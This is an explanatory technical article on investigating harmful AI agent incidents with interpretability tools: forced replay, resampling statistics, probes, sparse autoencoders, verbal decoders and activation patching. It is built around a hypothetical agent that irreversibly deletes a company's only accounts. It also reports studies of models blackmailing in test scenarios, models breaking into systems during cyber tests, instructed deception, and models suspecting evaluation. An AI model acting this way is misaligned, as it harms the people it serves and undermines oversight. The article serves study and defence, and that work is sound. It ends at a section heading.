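# Inspecting model internals on a reproduced incident to explain a harmful output

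## What a replayed incident lets an investigator measure

A large language model is a program that continues a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. It chooses each token by arithmetic on billions of numbers called weights. The weights are set during training and do not change in ordinary use. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how this arithmetic produces the model's output. Researchers mostly do this work in laboratories, on questions they choose, but a developer can also use the same methods to investigate why a model did harm.

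Incidents are harder to investigate when they involve AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as a browser or a command line and act over many steps. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) define an incident as an event that involves the use of an agent and directly or indirectly causes harm. They expect that investigators will sometimes need to run the event again. Investigators can do this with the incident transcript and the retained checkpoint. The transcript is the complete token record of the episode: the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's messages, the model's hidden reasoning, its tool calls, the tools' outputs and the harmful output. The checkpoint is the stored weights of the exact model version that produced the harmful output.

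In a hypothetical case, an office agent is told to free space on a shared drive. It reads in a note that the largest folder is a test copy, and it deletes the folder, which held the only copy of the company's accounts.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers often thousands long, which then passes through a stack of layers. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) gives the usual description of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that serves as a shared channel between the layers. Attention heads and MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) read from this channel and add their results back to it. Attention heads fetch information from other positions in the text, while MLPs work on one position at a time. An activation is the vector that the model has computed at a given layer and position.

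Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the process as a sum. Leaving out a rescaling step, the stream after layer L is

h(L) = h(0) + [Attn(1) + MLP(1)] + … + [Attn(L) + MLP(L)]

where h(0) is the vector for the token itself and each bracket holds what one layer added. Because the contributions add up, any component can influence any later one, including components many layers on, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out. The sum also gives an investigator something to take apart: one can remove a single term and see what changes. After the last layer the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling routine draws one.

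Attention runs in one direction. A head at position 500 can read positions 1 to 500 and never position 501. So the activation at layer L and position t is a fixed function of two things:

h(L, t) = F(weights; token 1, …, token t)

The only random step is drawing the next token, and the drawn token is in the transcript. Anything the model carries from one token to the next can be recomputed from the tokens. The contents of the shared drive affected the office agent's activations only through the text that the tools returned.

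### Forced replay

Anyone with the transcript and the retained checkpoint can recover the activations behind every token by forced replay, which means feeding the logged tokens through the checkpoint without sampling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses this procedure to check whether a company is serving the model it advertises. Its verifier feeds in the prompt and the generated tokens as one sequence and obtains the activations at all positions in a single pass, often at three to five times the speed of ordinary generation. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) also gives a slower version, teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each next token and the program appends the recorded token regardless.

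Forced replay works even on rare events because it supplies the recorded tokens, however improbable, instead of sampling new ones. Suppose the office agent would delete the folder in one run out of fifty. Most fresh runs would end harmlessly and reveal little about the deletion, whereas a forced replay reproduces the vectors from the run in which it happened, apart from small rounding differences. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found differences of this kind even when a model always takes its most probable token.

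The replay also gives the probability that the model assigned to each logged token. For example, the token that opened the delete command might have had a probability of 0.03, with every later token nearly certain. The investigator would then know that the episode turned toward deletion at that token. These probabilities do not give the overall rate of deletion, because the agent could have deleted the folder with many other commands. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in one command gives only the chance of that exact wording.

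A clean replay also doesn't authenticate the log. As Karvonen and colleagues point out, it shows that a text and a set of activations are consistent, which would also be true if a person had typed the text. If someone had forged the delete command, the checkpoint would still produce activations consistent with it.

### Resampling

Resampling means restarting generation many times from a chosen point in the transcript and counting how often the harmful action recurs. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it acts) cannot support causal claims, because it is only one sample from the distribution of chains the model could produce. The researchers took 20 transcripts from each of four models in a test scenario, all ending in blackmail, and restarted generation 100 times from every sentence of the reasoning.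 Models often restate a deleted thought a few lines later, so the researchers also compared only the runs in which the thought did not reappear. Sentences that laid out a plan affected the outcome more than sentences about self-preservation, which had almost no effect even though a reader of the log would naturally take them for the motive.

The same caution applies to logs that show a model behaving well. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, investigated several break-ins that its models committed during cybersecurity tests in 2026. In one of them, the model stopped after recognising a real company. When restarted from that point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs.

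A count of this kind needs a confidence interval. If the true deletion rate is p, the chance of seeing no deletions in 50 restarts is (1 − p)^50. This equals 5% when p is about 0.058, so a true rate of nearly 6% would still produce no deletions one time in twenty. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 restarts with no deletions. For 83 deletions in 100 restarts, the exact 95% interval runs from about 74% to 90%. At the lower rate, 83 or more deletions would occur 2.5% of the time, and at the upper rate, 83 or fewer would. If an altered transcript then gave 75 deletions in 100 restarts, the drop of 8 percentage points would have a standard error of almost 6 points, so it would be weak evidence that the alteration had any effect.

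These calculations assume independent draws. Restarts from one point are independent draws for estimating what happens from that point, but they provide little evidence about the rest of the episode. Anthropic notes that taking more samples from the same actions would hardly have made one of its estimates more precise. The standard correction for clustered samples divides the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of draws per point and ρ is their correlation. With ten draws from each of ten points and ρ = 0.5, a hundred runs carry about as much information as 18 independent ones. Grading adds further error, since another language model usually decides which runs count as harmful. For this reason, Anthropic trusts differences between conditions more than absolute rates.

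The restart point also matters a lot, because a restart just before the delete command keeps all the reasoning that led up to it, and the model may continue to follow that reasoning. Macar and colleagues tested this effect by giving a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer. They chose 40 cases in which the reasoning followed the hint without mentioning it, and copied the opening of that reasoning into a prompt that had no hint. The longer the copied part, the more often the model gave the hinted answer.

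An investigator who makes a counterfactual edit, a deliberate change to one part of the transcript, therefore has to consider how that part influenced the text after it. Removing the note about the test copy but keeping the agent's later reasoning would understate the note's effect. Edits to the reasoning itself can also be misleading. In their blackmail tests, Macar and colleagues found that sentences they wrote by hand or took from other contexts had effects near zero, while sentences with the same meaning that they sampled from the model at that point in the transcript had much larger effects. A null result from a clumsy edit may only show that the model ignored the edit.

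### What the log must contain

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes an agent's run as a loop in which the model writes a completion, often with internal reasoning, the completion triggers a tool call, and the result feeds into the next step. If tokens from any step are missing, the replay is unreliable from that point on, because every later activation depends on them.

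| Missing from the log | What the investigator can no longer do |
|---|---|
| Hidden reasoning | Recover the true activations behind the action, or compare them with the grounds the model gave |
| Tool outputs | Tell a false note from a true one that the model misread |
| Context summaries | Reconstruct what the model had before it late in a long run |
| Sampled tokens, as distinct from their text | Align the replay exactly, or separate the model's words from inserted ones |
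| System prompt and records of the surrounding software | Separate the developer's instructions from the model's own tendencies |
| Model version and sampling settings | Trust the replay at all (version), or match the rate in real use (settings) |

Investigators can easily overlook the summaries in a long run. When the run outgrows the amount of text that the model can take in, the surrounding software replaces the older part with a summary. An archive that keeps the whole conversation but drops the summary includes text the model no longer had, so a replay from it is wrong. A summary can have a large effect. In one of the incidents that Anthropic examined, the share of answers in which the model admitted a possible real-world impact rose from near zero to about 40% after such a summary.

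The investigator needs a record of the sampled tokens as well as the text, because the same text can split into tokens in more than one way. Resampling beyond the next action also requires a working copy of the tools or a stand-in for them. Anthropic had a Claude model invent the tool outputs, so its multi-step rates depend partly on how convincing those outputs were.

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs by default and retain them longer when an incident comes to light. They reported in 2025 that Anthropic generally stored inputs and outputs for 30 days, or for up to two years when it detected a violation of its policies. They also reported that some Anthropic and OpenAI customers had agreements that the company would store nothing. For those customers, there may be no transcript to replay.

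### Four questions, and two kinds of answer

An investigator who asks "Why did the agent delete the folder?" may want to know several different things. One is which input mattered, such as whether the folder would have survived without the note. Another is which internal representation carried the note's influence to the command, many tokens later. The investigator may also want to know why training left the model able or inclined to act this way, or what the model represented as true, for example that the folder was worthless or that it might be valuable.

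*Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) groups the available methods in a similar way, by whether they address the training process, the input tokens, the model's internals or the model's explanations of itself. The last category is an imperfect match, since the reasons a model writes down may differ from what its computation represented. Ezell and colleagues warn that written reasoning is not always faithful, and they use the term "cognitive error" for flaws in an agent's behaviour without assuming that it has a human-like mind. Answering one question can leave the others open. For example, proof that the note mattered would not explain why the agent believed an unsigned note.

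Much of the dispute after an incident is about the third question, and it tends to be over whether the model or the prompt was responsible. Both answers are claims about runs that did not take place. Write r(W, C) for the rate at which weights W produce the harmful action in context C. A disposition is a tendency, fixed in the weights by training, to produce a kind of behaviour across a range of contexts. Attributing the deletion to a disposition means claiming that r stays high for these weights when the drive, the wording and the note all change, and that r would be lower for weights without the training in question. A prompt artifact is behaviour that depends on incidental or misleading content of one context and disappears when that content changes. Calling the deletion a prompt artifact means claiming that r falls to near zero once the note is gone.

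The incident pairs one set of weights with one context, and the output depended on both. The same weights would not have deleted anything if the user had asked for a poem, and other weights given the same transcript might have stopped to ask the owner. To separate the two contributions, an investigator has to compare runs that vary both the weights and the context. An output can also reflect both a disposition of the model and an artifact of the context, depending on the range of contexts considered. A model that trusts any note it finds has a disposition, but in the office case that disposition would look like an artifact of one note. Anyone who claims that a model has a disposition therefore has to specify the contexts in which it is supposed to hold.

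Investigators can gather evidence from inside the model in stages, each more demanding than the last. Barez and colleagues describe a spectrum from correlation to cause. The first stage is reading activations from a forced replay. A probe, a simple classifier trained to detect some property in activations, might find "this is a copy" as the delete command begins. But a model can hold information that it does not use, and Barez and colleagues likewise note that a probe's deception flag could be a false alarm until someone intervenes. To intervene, the investigator changes the activation, continues running the model, and measures whether deletion becomes less likely. If it does, the representation helped cause the action, for these weights and in this context. To investigate where the representation came from, the investigator then compares checkpoints from before and after a stage of training,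 which requires the developer to have kept the earlier weights too.

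## Reading activations with probes, sparse autoencoders and verbal decoders

A forced replay of the office agent's run gives the investigator one vector for every layer at every token. If the model has 60 layers and its vectors have 5,000 entries, a log of 10,000 tokens produces 3 billion numbers, and no single number means much. Researchers have built several kinds of tools to make these vectors readable. An investigator uses a probe to answer one question chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks a vector into parts drawn from a learned dictionary, and a verbal decoder produces a description of the vector in words. None of these tools changes the run, so their evidence is correlational.

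### Linear probes

A linear probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the activation at one layer and position, w is a vector of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The output p is an estimate of how likely it is that the property is present. To train a probe, the investigator collects texts with and without the property, labels them, runs them through the checkpoint, and adjusts w and b until p matches the labels.

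Suppose the investigator wants to know whether the office agent represented the folder as the only copy of the accounts. A probe for this might be trained on several hundred transcripts in which an agent handles a folder, half of them with a backup and half without. The incident can't supply this data, because it is a single run and its label is in dispute. The property also has to be one that somebody can label. It is easy to label whether a backup exists but hard to label whether a model means to deceive, so researchers often instruct a model to lie and use the instruction as the label. A probe trained that way may have learned to detect the instruction rather than an intent to deceive.

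A probe trained on vectors with 5,000 entries can easily fit accidental patterns. For any labels on up to 5,001 activations in general position, some choice of w and b will reproduce them, even if the labels are random. Perfect accuracy on the training texts is therefore not evidence that the probe has found a real pattern, and the investigator has to score it on texts that were not used in training.

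The investigator can also retrain the probe on shuffled labels, which works best when all texts in a group get the same label. If the texts come from 40 scenarios, for example, the investigator gives each scenario a random label that all its texts share. A probe that still does well on held-out texts has learned to recognise scenarios. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a control of this kind in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave each word a random label and judged a probe by how much better it did on the real task than on the random one.

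Shuffling does not help if a surface cue correlates with the property in the real data. In that case, the investigator needs matched texts, which share their wording but differ in the property. "The backup of this folder finished before the disk failed" and "The disk failed before the backup of this folder finished" contain the same words, but the backup exists only in the first case. A probe that separates many such pairs is using more than vocabulary. Without such pairs, a probe can score highly by detecting a surface cue. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Sahoo and colleagues in which very accurate probes had picked up the format of the task.

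A text-only baseline is a classifier given the same labelled texts as the probe, but no activations. It can use word counts, or it can be another language model that reads the transcript. If it predicts the labels as well as the probe does, the investigator could have learned as much by reading the log carefully, though the model may still hold the representation in question.

The probe also has to work on the kind of text in the incident. A probe trained on short factual statements may behave differently at token 8,000 of an agent's log. The investigator will usually run it on every token, and a probe that wrongly fires on 1% of tokens would flag about 100 places in a 10,000-token log with nothing wrong in it. One flag near the delete command is therefore weak evidence until the investigator knows how often the probe flags ordinary tokens.

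### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE needs no labels. It is a small network that learns, from a large stock of activations, to rewrite each one as a sum of a few directions from a big dictionary. The encoder computes how strongly each direction is present, and the decoder adds the directions up again:

f = ReLU(W · h + b₁)

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each direction dᵢ is a feature, and the feature "fires" when its value fᵢ is above zero. Training minimises

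loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises the sum of the feature values, which pushes most of them to zero. Designers usually fix the length of each direction dᵢ, because the network could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the values and lengthening the directions. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the largest few values. The dictionary has many more features than the activation vector has entries. For example, a widely used SAE for GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, has 24,576 features for activations with 768 entries.

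The training loss does not depend on what the features mean, so they must be labelled afterwards. Usually, a language model is shown the texts on which a feature fires most strongly and writes a phrase describing them. The label may then be scored by how well it predicts where the feature fires. Because the label is based on the strongest activations, it may not fit the texts on which the feature fires at a quarter of its maximum, and the value in an incident may well be in that range. The label also describes what the texts have in common, which need not be what the model uses the feature for.

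Whatever the dictionary fails to capture is left in the reconstruction error, ε = h − ĥ. The error is often large. For the SAE that Tiwari and colleagues used, which has 16,384 features and reads layer 20 of Google's open model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, the reconstruction had a mean cosine similarity of 0.89 with the original and a normalised squared error of 0.21. So about a fifth of the signal, measured this way, was outside the features. The model computes with all of h, error included, and a probe on h can use it too:

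w · h = w · ĥ + w · ε

This makes negative findings from an SAE weak. If no feature for "only copy" fired before the deletion, the model may have lacked that representation, the representation may be in ε, or the dictionary may have no entry for it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the gaps in SAE features' coverage as unpredictable. Another SAE trained on the same activations might also learn a different dictionary, with one feature for concealment where the first has separate features for hidden files, lies and camouflage.

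### A feature labelled "concealment"

Suppose a feature labelled "concealment" fires strongly on the token just before the delete command in the replay of the office agent's run. This activation alone would not establish that the agent knew it was destroying something and meant to hide it.

The investigator should first check how many features fired on that token. If each of 24,576 features fires on one token in 500, about 49 will be active on any given token. Someone who reads 49 labels looking for something sinister has a good chance of finding it. Writing down the labels of interest before opening the results removes most of this problem. If the investigator found the feature only by browsing, they have to test it on other runs.

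The log may mention concealment. The system prompt might include an instruction to skip hidden files, or a tool might have listed a hidden folder, and attention heads can carry that information forward to the delete command. To check, the investigator replaces "hidden" with a neutral word throughout the log, including in the agent's later reasoning, and does a forced replay of the edited tokens. If the feature stops activating, it was responding to the text. The investigator can also paste the same folder listing into a run where the agent only reports how full the drive is. If the feature activates there too, it isn't specific to the deletion.

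The feature's label may also be wrong. The investigator should read examples from the feature's full range of values, especially those near its value in the incident, and then write new texts to test the label. Some should describe concealment without using the usual words for it, such as an employee leaving a loss out of a report. Others should use those words without describing concealment, as in "the sun was hidden by clouds". If the feature activates on the second kind of text but not the first, it is detecting the words rather than concealment.

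The feature may also be common in harmless runs. To check, the investigator can compare the incident with runs in which an agent deleted a folder with the owner's approval, aligning them at the delete command. If the feature fires in 45 of 50 approved deletions, it probably responds to deletion in general, or just to typing a command. If it fires in only 1 of 50, that is stronger evidence of a link to the harmful deletion, but the incident is still a single observation. The investigator can collect more observations by resampling until the harmful deletion has happened many times, then checking how often the feature fires in those runs.

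Even if the reading survives all of this, the investigator still has to intervene on the feature to learn whether it influenced the command.

### A failure that turned out to be about one word

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, asked whether SAE features can separate a model's failed runs from its successful ones. They were motivated by failures of AI agents but tested a much simpler model and task. GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights and can't follow instructions or use tools, had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". A program generated 300 prompts from 29 names, eight objects, eight places and four sentence patterns. They averaged the SAE features at layer 8 over the last three tokens of each prompt and compared the values between failures and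 successes.

GPT-2 small got 239 prompts right and 61 wrong. After a strict correction for testing 24,576 features at once, 146 features still differed significantly between the two groups. The strongest had a mean value of 10.28 on failed prompts and 0.18 on successful ones. Its automatic label, which had scored 96 out of 100, was about cryptographic keys. The researchers at first interpreted this to mean that something about cryptography was interfering with the model's handling of names.

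Most of the failures actually involved one of the eight objects, "the keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with keys and on only 19 of the other 255. The feature was responding to the word "keys" in sentences that had nothing to do with cryptography, so its label was wrong on the prompts that mattered, despite a near-perfect score.

Three controls then undermined the proposed mechanism. The researchers first ablated the feature, removing its contribution at every token of the keys prompts. If the feature had been causing the failures, accuracy should have risen, but it fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two. They also trained a classifier to predict failure and measured it by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success. The AUC was nearly the same whether the classifier used the raw activations (0.929),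 the top 100 SAE features (0.927) or all the SAE features (0.933). Finally, they generated the prompts again with other random seeds. Across five seeds, the failure rate on keys prompts stayed between 75% and 93%, but the "cryptographic keys" feature ranked first only in the original run, where the features that replaced it in other runs had been almost level with it.

The paper has no text-only baseline, but its counts are enough to calculate one. A rule that predicts failure whenever the prompt contains "keys" catches 42 of the 61 failures and wrongly flags 3 of the 239 successes, which gives an AUC of 0.838. The top SAE feature alone had an AUC of 0.839, so it predicted failure about as well as searching the prompt for that word.

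The ablation is the least conclusive of the controls. It removed one feature at one layer, and Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi accept that the cause could be spread over several features or sit earlier in the model. A study of one small model also doesn't show how often such mistakes happen in large ones. But the researchers had favourable conditions, with 300 nearly identical prompts, short enough to read by hand, and a known right answer for each. Someone investigating a real incident has long logs that differ in hundreds of ways, and any of these differences could have the same role as the keys in this study.

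### What the probe reads and what changes the answer

Tiwari and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded the activation at the last token before it answered "True" or "False". Their probe, a direction in activation space, separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98. They then asked which SAE features account for the probe's success, and whether the model uses the same features to produce its answers.

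They ranked the features in two ways. One ranking used the alignment of each feature with the probe,

cᵢ = w · dᵢ

The other ranking used the average size of the gradient of M with respect to fᵢ, where M is the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False". The gradient estimates how much a small change in the feature would change M. The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 features, though that is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance.

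The researchers then ablated sets of 16 features and counted how often the model's answer flipped. They also measured how far the probe's reading moved, relative to its size. The figures are means over five seeds, with 600 statements per seed.

| The 16 features removed | Answers that flipped | Shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen for alignment and activation together | 17.6% | 0.399 |
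| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Removing the features most aligned with the probe changed the probe's reading more than three times as much as removing the features high in both rankings, but flipped half as many answers. An investigator who explained the probe by listing its best-aligned features would mostly list features that had little effect on what the model did.

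The top row limits this conclusion. Alignment doesn't measure whether a feature is active. When the researchers also accounted for how strongly each feature fired, removing 16 features flipped nearly as many answers as removing the whole probe direction, which flipped 18.1%. So this probe did track something the model used, and the mistake was to decompose it by alignment alone, as one naturally would. For an incident, it is therefore more useful to compute fᵢcᵢ, the amount each feature added to the probe's reading, at the token in question.

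The contrast is also weaker in the stricter test, in which the researchers ranked features on half of the statements and ablated them on the other half. Features high in both rankings flipped 12.2% of answers, against 8.5% for features high only in the probe's ranking. The flips had little to do with honesty, because the features pushed the model towards "True" whether or not that was the right answer. In a run with 800 statements, ablation changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. All these results come from one model, one layer and one SAE.

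The paper's appendix reports a result that matters just as much for investigators. The researchers also trained probes by logistic regression, the most common method, with different penalties on large weights. Training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%, but the 30 features with the largest weights changed almost completely. Under the strongest penalty, their overlap with the features found under no penalty was 0.07, where 1 would mean identical sets. Investigators therefore can't say which features such a probe relies on without specifying the penalty, even though it hardly affects training accuracy.

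### The dispute over baselines

Raw activations predicted failure as well as the SAE features did, which is typical. In 2025 several groups compared SAEs with simpler methods, and the SAEs mostly did worse. Wu, Arora and colleagues built AxBench, a benchmark that scores methods on detecting a given concept in a text and on steering, which means pushing the model towards a concept during generation. On two Gemma models, the best detector was the difference in means, which takes the average activation on text with the concept, subtracts the average on text without it, and uses the result as a probe. Prompting was best at steering, and the SAEs were not competitive at either task. A later paper, *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders Can Outperform Simple Baselines*, disputes the steering result.

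Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had released a large public set of SAEs, reported similar trouble in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025). An ordinary linear probe detected harmful intent in users' prompts almost perfectly, even on kinds of prompts absent from its training data. Probes limited to a few SAE features did worse, and the gap was wider on the unfamiliar prompts. The team then moved much of its effort away from SAEs.

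Defenders of SAEs reply that these are the wrong tests. Peng, Movva and colleagues make this argument in a 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. A probe will usually do better when researchers already know the concept and can label examples of it. An SAE can reveal a concept that nobody thought to look for, but a benchmark with a fixed list of concepts doesn't measure that. Even the DeepMind team found SAEs of some use for noticing spurious correlations in datasets.

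The two positions are compatible because they concern different jobs, both of which are part of an incident investigation. Whether the office agent represented the folder as the only copy is a known question with obvious labels, so the investigator should train a probe. Why it trusted an unsigned note is a much more open question, and browsing SAE features may suggest an explanation. But suggesting hypotheses is a low bar, because a hypothesis from an SAE is valuable only if it is better than what the investigator would have got from reading the log. In the GPT-2 study, a simple count of failures per object would have shown the problem with "the keys" straight away. Tiwari and colleagues also cite Ma and colleagues (2026), who found that the SAE features picked out by contrasting reasoning with other text often reflected typical words and not the reasoning. On this evidence, an SAE is a reasonable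 source of leads, but the investigation should not end with them.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a newer tool for the same exploratory job, and it removes the step of interpreting features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, build it from two copies of the model under investigation. One copy, the verbaliser, has a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector, and the activation goes into that prompt in the place of one token. The verbaliser then writes a few short paragraphs, z. The other copy, the reconstructor, sees only z and tries to rebuild the activation. The training loss is

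loss = ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, in which descriptions that lead to better reconstructions earn a higher reward, and a penalty keeps its writing close to normal language. Anthropic describes the early explanations as uninsightful and says that they become more informative as the reconstructions improve. The measure of progress is

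FVE = 1 − (mean squared error of R(z)) / (mean squared error of always guessing the average activation)

The NLAs in the paper reached values of 0.6 to 0.8, so they too leave a good part of the activation unexplained.

This loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the verbaliser and reconstructor could in principle learn a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

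When an NLA's output sounds like a train of thought, that style comes partly from the prompt used to produce its first training data. Untrained verbalisers wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained them on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked it to list what a language model must be "thinking about" at the point where a text breaks off, and they acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

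The main danger is confabulation, because NLA descriptions often contain plainly false claims about the text in front of the model. In one case, the description of a text about Korean historical records included a particular chronicle that did not appear in the text. The researchers had a second model extract and check such claims. Claims were right more often when they concerned the general theme rather than names or quotations, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens rather than appearing once. Deleting a true claim from the description hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so this is a weak test of any single claim. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training.

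These checks work because there is text to compare against, but no one can check in the same way whether a model believed or planned something. A verbaliser is a full language model, and it may add inferences of its own. If an activation encodes an agent, a deletion and some accounts, the verbaliser could write that the agent is knowingly destroying records, because that often happens in stories with those elements. A probe or an SAE does far simpler arithmetic on the activation, so it is less able to add information that the activation doesn't encode.

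Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested claims about the model's beliefs indirectly, by looking for signs that it suspected it was being tested. They decoded the activations at 50 random tokens in each transcript from Claude Opus 4.6 and counted the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. They counted 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. The share of transcripts counted was above 5% in 10 of 16 actual evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its output. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic, the share fell or stayed the same in every one. The measure therefore moves in the expected direction, but a share of 20% does not mean that the model sees a 20% chance that it is being tested.

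An NLA can also miss things. On one evaluation, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA detected that suspicion, partly because the 50 tokens rarely fell on the right passage. Even descriptions of tokens next to the written suspicion left it out. The choice of layer also matters. On a model with a planted flaw, an NLA near the middle layer mentioned a concept that another NLA, two-thirds of the way through the model, did not. Describing each activation takes about 500 tokens of output, and the researchers consider it impractical to cover every token of a log longer than about 10,000 tokens, so somebody has to choose which parts of a long agent run to examine.

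For the office agent, it would be sensible to sample several descriptions at each token leading up to the delete command and look for recurring themes. These descriptions need the same controls as the "concealment" feature, because in the two flagged coding sessions the NLA had picked up a topic of conversation, not a suspicion. Anthropic raises the same doubt about its own incident work. When a model is writing out an argument for carrying on, a description such as "building a justification" may only describe the text.

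### The template lens

The template lens, or T-lens, is cruder and easier to check. For each word v, it starts from the average activation m(v, L) at layer L just before that word in a large body of text. It then measures how closely the activation from the replay resembles this average. A public version for the open model Qwen3.6-27B, released as *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, uses the cosine:

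score(v, L, t) = cos(h(L, t), m(v, L))

A score near 1 means the two vectors point in almost the same direction. If the score for "backup" rises while the office agent is writing about something else, the activation has become more like those that usually come before "backup".

The T-lens doesn't generate text, so it can't confabulate the way an NLA does. But it relies on averages, and an average includes everything its contexts have in common. The activations before "hide" come from places where a verb comes next, and perhaps disproportionately from crime stories and children's games, so a high score may reflect any of these. In Anthropic's version, the output is also only a score for a single word, which doesn't distinguish "I will hide this" from "I must not hide this" or from a user's question about hiding. The public version includes phrases such as "New Zealand", which helps more with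 names than with this problem.

The T-lens also produces so many scores that some suggestive word will nearly always score high somewhere. The basic public version covers 13,174 words and phrases at 64 layers, or about 843,000 scores per token. A score means little unless the investigator chose the word and layers beforehand and compared the score with those from similar passages in harmless runs.

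Anthropic used both tools on its 2026 incidents. It treats agreement between them as meaningful evidence that a concept was present in the activations, but warns that the results are still hard to interpret. Agreement helps against confabulation, because an average of stored activations can't produce an invented explanation to match the NLA's. It helps much less against a misleading log. Both tools read the same activations, so if a tool output in the office agent's run contained the word "hidden", both might register concealment just because of that word.

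## Testing causes by patching, ablating and steering activations

An investigator can intervene on activations in three main ways to test whether the model used what a probe, an SAE or a verbal decoder found. Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another run. Ablation removes a component's contribution, often by setting it to its average. Steering adds or subtracts a direction in the activations while the model generates text.

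### One patch, step by step

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the usual procedure. For the office agent it would go like this:

1. Choose the incident run and a matched control run, which differs in one respect and ends without the deletion. Here the control is the same transcript with "live copy" in place of "test copy".
2. Choose a metric. A model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, before it computes probabilities. The metric here is the logit of the token that opens the delete command minus the logit of the token that opens a harmless command.
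3. Run the model on the incident transcript and store its activations.
4. Run the model on the control transcript, but overwrite one activation with the stored value, such as the residual stream at layer 30 on the last token of the note.
5. Measure how far the metric moved, then repeat for other layers and positions.

Suppose the logit difference is +4 in the incident run, −2 in the control run, and +2.5 in the control run with the patch. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, put such results on a common scale:

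score = (patched − control) / (incident − control)

score = (2.5 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75

On a scale where 0 means the patch had no effect and 1 means it fully reproduced the incident's preference for deleting, patching this one activation scored 0.75.

The scores of different activations need not add up to 1. The note's influence passes through many layers on its way to the command, and a patch at any of them can transfer it, so layer 30 might score 0.75 and layer 31 might score 0.8. Some high scores are guaranteed. If the two transcripts differ in a single token, copying that token's vector at the bottom of the model turns the control into the incident run, so the score is exactly 1. Copying the residual stream after the last layer at the final position also gives 1, because the next token's logits depend on nothing else. Patches at the layers in between are more useful. If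 patches at the note stop working around layer 35 and patches at the command start working there, attention heads probably moved the information from the note to the command at about that depth.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching the residual stream first, then individual heads and MLPs. Path patching, the most fine-grained version, lets the change reach only one chosen later component. It can distinguish a component that passes a signal on from one that only amplifies or dampens it.

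### What the control run holds fixed

Patching can only find activations that differ between the two runs. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds the components that distinguish Merkel from Biden. It misses any component that registers a question about political leaders, because both prompts contain one. An investigator can ask several questions about the same incident by changing the comparison prompt.

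| Change made in the control | What patching then traces |
|---|---|
| "Test copy" becomes "live copy" | The claim that the folder is disposable |
| The note names another folder | Which folder the claim applies to |
| The user asks for a list of folders instead of more space | The goal of freeing space |
| Unrelated text of the same length replaces the note | Everything about the note, including its presence |

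As with any counterfactual edit, reasoning that the agent wrote after reading the note can carry the note's influence into the control. The investigator can edit that reasoning to match, which keeps the metric on the harmful command but may feed the model words it would never have written. Alternatively, the investigator can measure the effect earlier, where the agent starts to reason about the note. This avoids invented reasoning but moves the metric to a token that is not itself harmful.

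Any result also holds only for the prompts tested. Patching between one incident and one control provides evidence about those two transcripts, and the investigator needs more pairs before concluding anything about how the model usually handles notes.

### Choosing a metric

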